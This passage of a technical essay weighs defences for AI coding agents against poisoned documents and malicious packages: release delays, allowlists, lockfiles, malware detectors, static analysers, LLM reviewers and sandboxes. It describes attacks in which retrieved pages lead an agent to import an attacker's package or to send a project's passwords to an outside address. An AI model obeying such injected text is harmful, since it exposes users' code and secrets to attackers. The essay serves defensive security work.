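A package's age, publisher, downloads and release history are more informative. The real matplotlib has been public for two decades, while an attacker's variant may be a few days old. But legitimate packages can also be new, and an attacker can upload a package months before planting the poisoned documents.

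An installer can also refuse any release younger than, say, seven days, which gives other people time to find malicious ones. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has a setting for this. *MalGuard* (2025), which presents a detector for Python packages, suggests that removal can be quick once somebody looks. The researchers scanned 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over less than six weeks, confirmed 113 as malicious and reported them, and PyPI soon removed 109. (The paper's removal date falls before the end of its collection period, so the exact delay is unclear.)

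A delay only helps if somebody examines the package in the meantime. The delay should start with each release, not with the package's first appearance, because an attacker could upload a harmless version and add the malicious code later. The delay also holds back security fixes, so the operator needs a way to make exceptions.

### Allowlists and lockfiles

An allowlist permits only approved packages. It would stop matplotlib_safe however old the package was and however persuasive the tutorial.

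Ye and colleagues object that allowlists would make popular packages even more dominant. They asked two models to complete a line importing a machine-learning package, 100 times each. DeepSeek-v3 chose sklearn every time, and GPT-4o chose it 98 times, under one of its two names. If assistants could recommend only approved packages, a good new library would have even less chance of finding users.

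This is a serious objection to a vendor imposing one list on all its customers, but a single company may reasonably accept the drawback. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, worked with a large software company that listed 584 Python packages used in some of its products. PyPI hosts more than 400,000, according to *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026). Those products used about 0.1% of the registry, so an allowlist would mainly delay the addition of new packages.

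A list of approved package names doesn't protect against a malicious release of a package on the list. Attackers compromised event-stream, a JavaScript package with two million weekly downloads, to steal the keys to Bitcoin wallets. Approving every release separately would take a lot of work, since the company's 584 packages had 1,596 releases in 37 days, about 43 a day.

A lockfile reduces this work by recording the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a fingerprint of its contents. In strict mode, the installer accepts only what the file lists, so a new release has no effect until somebody updates the lockfile. A program that imports matplotlib_safe would stop with an error because the package is not in the file.

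But the ordinary command for adding a package also updates the lockfile, which then pins a malicious package like any other. The lockfile therefore does little against a poisoned recommendation if an agent can add entries without approval.

### How accurate are malware detectors?

A detector can inspect the package itself, which contains the evidence that the tutorial lacks. Montaruli and colleagues trained a large set of decision trees on features such as calls to security-sensitive functions and signs of obfuscation (disguising code to make it harder to analyse). They tested the detector over 37 days on about 92,000 PyPI packages, 216 of them malicious.

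| False-positive rate | Malicious packages flagged, of 216 | False alarms per day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 247 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 21 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 2 | 53% |

PyPI's maintainers need results like those in the bottom row of the table. PyPI started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and ended it two years later because it produced too many false positives. The maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for such work.

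A team that uses a code assistant can tolerate the false alarms in the top row. If it adds five new packages a week, a false-positive rate of 10% means one false alarm every two weeks on average. If a detector for documents had the same rate and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in more than 99% of requests that retrieve 50 documents.

The comparison is less favourable when one package brings in many others. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found the average npm package relies on 79 others. At a false alarm rate of 10%, checking all 79 for the first time would produce about eight false alarms. Reusing stored verdicts would remove many of these, because the same popular packages turn up repeatedly.

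Established packages also seem to cause fewer false alarms. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 46 of the company's 1,596 releases, or 3%. No attacks on those packages occurred during the test, so the test could not measure recall.

Guo and colleagues compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign JavaScript packages. The table shows four of them, with false-positive rates calculated from the published results.

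| Detector | How it decides | Malicious flagged | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static version | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 99% | 86% |
| GuardDog | Mainly looks for suspicious install scripts and links | 90% | 2.5% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 94% | 1.5% |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone and challenges its own verdict | 44% | 0.7% |

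Malicious packages are hard to detect because they use the same functions as legitimate ones. A build script and a program that gives an attacker remote control both need to run commands. Packj flags any package that could do harm, so it flags nearly everything and its warnings are useless. The other tools look for evidence of malicious intent.

IntelGuard and SocketAI both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, yet their recall differed by 49 percentage points. This is a reason to be cautious about the trial in which DeepSeek-v3 did poorly at inspecting retrieved documents. DeepSeek-v3 might do better if it could compare the documents with examples of known attacks.

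These rates may not hold against a determined attacker. Four-fifths of the malicious npm packages used no evasion technique. When Montaruli and colleagues automatically disguised malicious Python packages, their best model's recall fell from 95% to 24%. Training on disguised examples made the model about 2.5 times as robust. GuardDog, which did well on npm, caught only 7% of undisguised malicious Python packages in their test at a low false-positive rate. Guo and colleagues' benchmark may also favour GuardDog, because the experts who confirmed the labels used GuardDog to find the code to examine.

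The scan has to finish before installation starts, because npm can run a package's install scripts with the user's full privileges before any program imports the package. In Guo and colleagues' collection, 82% of malicious versions declared such a script, whereas earlier research found install scripts in only 2.2% of npm packages. Turning install scripts off by default would therefore disrupt few legitimate packages, but a malicious package could still run other code when a program imports it. Of the 92 malicious Python packages that Montaruli and colleagues examined in detail, 35 had their malicious code in *setup.py*, which can run during installation, and the other 57 had it elsewhere.

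### Ordinary code checkers ignore a harmful import

Many teams already run automatic checks on new code, but these don't replace checking packages. In Ye and colleagues' test, poisoned documents had no significant effect on the results from Bandit, Pylint (code quality) or Flake8 (errors and style). The significance threshold was 0.0125 after correction for multiple tests. The closest results were 1.5 more Flake8 errors per response for matplotlib (p = 0.021) and a Pylint score 0.63 points lower for numpy (p = 0.033).

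A weakness of the test is that much of the code generated from poisoned documents did not contain the malicious import. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-v3 imported the attacker's package in 27% of responses for matplotlib, 16% for pandas and less than 2% for numpy. Comparing only the responses with the import would be fairer but would probably give the same result, because the dangerous operations are inside the package and the tools examine only the code that imports it.

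### Static analysis of insecure code

Static analysers, which examine a program without running it, are better suited to finding insecure code. Bandit and Semgrep mostly match patterns, such as a call to a risky function, while CodeQL can also follow data from one function to another. These tools don't use comments to determine what code does, so the false safety claims in Gadey and colleagues' poisoned documents should not affect their results.

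*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human verdicts on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested Semgrep and Bandit on three benchmarks. The table uses the second paper's results for working programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and counts a program as flagged if either tool raised an alert. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and share of insecure programs.

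| Analyser | Code | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | GPT-4o programs | 34% | 11% |
| Semgrep | GPT-4o programs | 54% | 32% |
| Both CodeQL and Semgrep | GPT-4o programs | 30% | 6% |
| Semgrep or Bandit | SecEvalPlus | 4% | 2% |
| Semgrep or Bandit | BaxBench | 32% | 36% |
| Semgrep or Bandit | RiskyPy | 94% | 86% |

The 94% detection rate on RiskyPy is misleading, because its designers chose tasks whose solutions the analysers flag. The analysers also flagged nearly all the secure programs. On SecEvalPlus, many of the weaknesses have no pattern that a rule could match, and the analysers missed almost all of them. On BaxBench, a set of web applications that researchers test with real exploits, secure programs were slightly more likely to be flagged than insecure ones. The most common alert on BaxBench concerned a network setting that the task required.

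The figures for GPT-4o programs are approximate. Firouzi and Ghafari say CodeQL agreed with the human verdicts on 61% of programs, but the precision and recall they report imply about 68%. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) gives CodeQL a similar recall of 28%.

Insecure programs are not rare. In Firouzi and Ghafari's sample, 39% of the programs were vulnerable, so about half of Semgrep's flags were right despite its many false alarms. The language-model judge that could scan a collection at ingestion had a lower false-positive rate, but only about 4% of its flags would be right, because so few entries were poisoned. The developer also has to fix a weakness in the code whether or not a poisoned document caused it.

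Insecure code is hard to fix automatically. Lunghi and colleagues stopped the model whenever Semgrep raised an alert, deleted the code from the flagged line onwards, added the alert to the prompt and let the model continue. On RiskyPy, this raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own code, without an analyser, gave almost the same result (63.5%) but used far more tokens.

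On BaxBench, the same method lowered the share from 38.9% to 28.6%. The alert about the network setting led the models to remove it in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. The applications then became unreachable.

Confirming a repair with the same analyser that flagged the problem is also a mistake. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs without any alerts rose by 47 percentage points, while the share that an independent judge considered working and secure rose by only 12 points.

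### Can another model review the code?

Language models find weaknesses that fixed rules miss. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes an experiment with 90 programs that an automated theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable. CodeQL, a rule-based analysis tool, flagged none of them. When the researchers asked the models that had written the programs to review 89 of them for security, the models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable.

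The models could evidently recognise many weaknesses that they had not avoided when writing code. But every program in the test was vulnerable, so a reviewer that flagged every program would have scored 100%. In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, DeepSeek V3 had the highest share of false alarms among the tools and models compared.

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested LLM agents on real vulnerabilities from Airbnb, where they work. Without knowing what to look for, the agent reviewed the change that had introduced a vulnerability in one test and a repository that already contained one in the other. A second model then decided whether acting on the agent's findings would have dealt with the vulnerability.

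GPT-5.5 had the highest recall for changes, at 57%, and Sonnet 4.6 had the highest for repositories, at 69%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 42–72% and 56–81%, because the tests included only 40 changes and 49 repositories. The tests were not specific to generated code. Many of the vulnerabilities also depended on Airbnb's own systems, so the planted weaknesses in Gadey and colleagues' study, such as SQL injection, might be easier to find.

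*The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that a reviewer from the same model family as the writer may miss the same problems, and recommends several independent reviewers, possibly with different models. It also warns that attackers can aim injected instructions at the reviewer. It would therefore be sensible to give the reviewer the request and the finished code, with comments removed, but not the retrieved documents. If the comments were left in, the writing model could pass on false claims of safety like those Gadey and colleagues describe.

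### Harm before the final review

An agent can do something irreversible before the code is finished, and all these checks would then come too late. *SecReason* (2026) notes that agents in automated environments write and run code with no human inspection in between.

Suppose a page about line charts contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The agent might obey it and then write a working chart program with the real matplotlib. Reviewing the finished program would reveal nothing wrong, because the harm came from a command the agent ran while writing it. A malicious package can also do damage when the agent installs it for a quick test, even if the agent later removes the import.

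A sandbox limits the files, passwords and network connections that the agent's commands can reach. This protection doesn't depend on detecting the poison. If the sandbox contains no passwords, the instruction in this example can't steal any. Restricting outgoing connections also helps, since about two-thirds of the malicious packages in Guo and colleagues' collection sent data to an attacker.

The restrictions have to cover installation too. For example, Codex cloud's setup scripts have full internet access, so a malicious package they install could still send data out. Data can also leave through a permitted site if it accepts uploads.

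A sandbox contains harm only while the agent works inside it. If the finished program imports matplotlib_safe or leaves out a security check, that problem goes with the program to the developer's machine or the company's servers.

### What human reviewers can judge

Ye and colleagues assume that developers install whatever is missing, which is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri cite a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues in which developers with AI assistants introduced more security bugs and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

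Even experts find open-ended review difficult. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, to label 50 generated programs as secure or insecure. The engineers agreed on only 33. One considered 30 of the programs secure and the other 17. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

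Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness in each program and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.94. The two studies used different programs and reviewers, but the difference in agreement suggests that people judge code much more consistently when they know what to look for.

Deciding whether a package is malicious also seems manageable. Guo and colleagues' three experts all agreed on 97.4% of the 7,787 packages they reviewed, and the work took about two minutes of expert time per package. Their task was easier because detectors had pointed them to the suspicious code and the packages came from collections of reported malware.

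A permission prompt should therefore cover something a developer can judge. An agent may run dozens of harmless commands during a task but add only one or two packages, so prompting for new packages interrupts the developer less than prompting for every command. If the prompt shows only the install command, the developer has to judge matplotlib_safe by its name. A more useful prompt would also show that the package is nine days old, that its publisher has no connection to matplotlib, and that the project already uses the real library.
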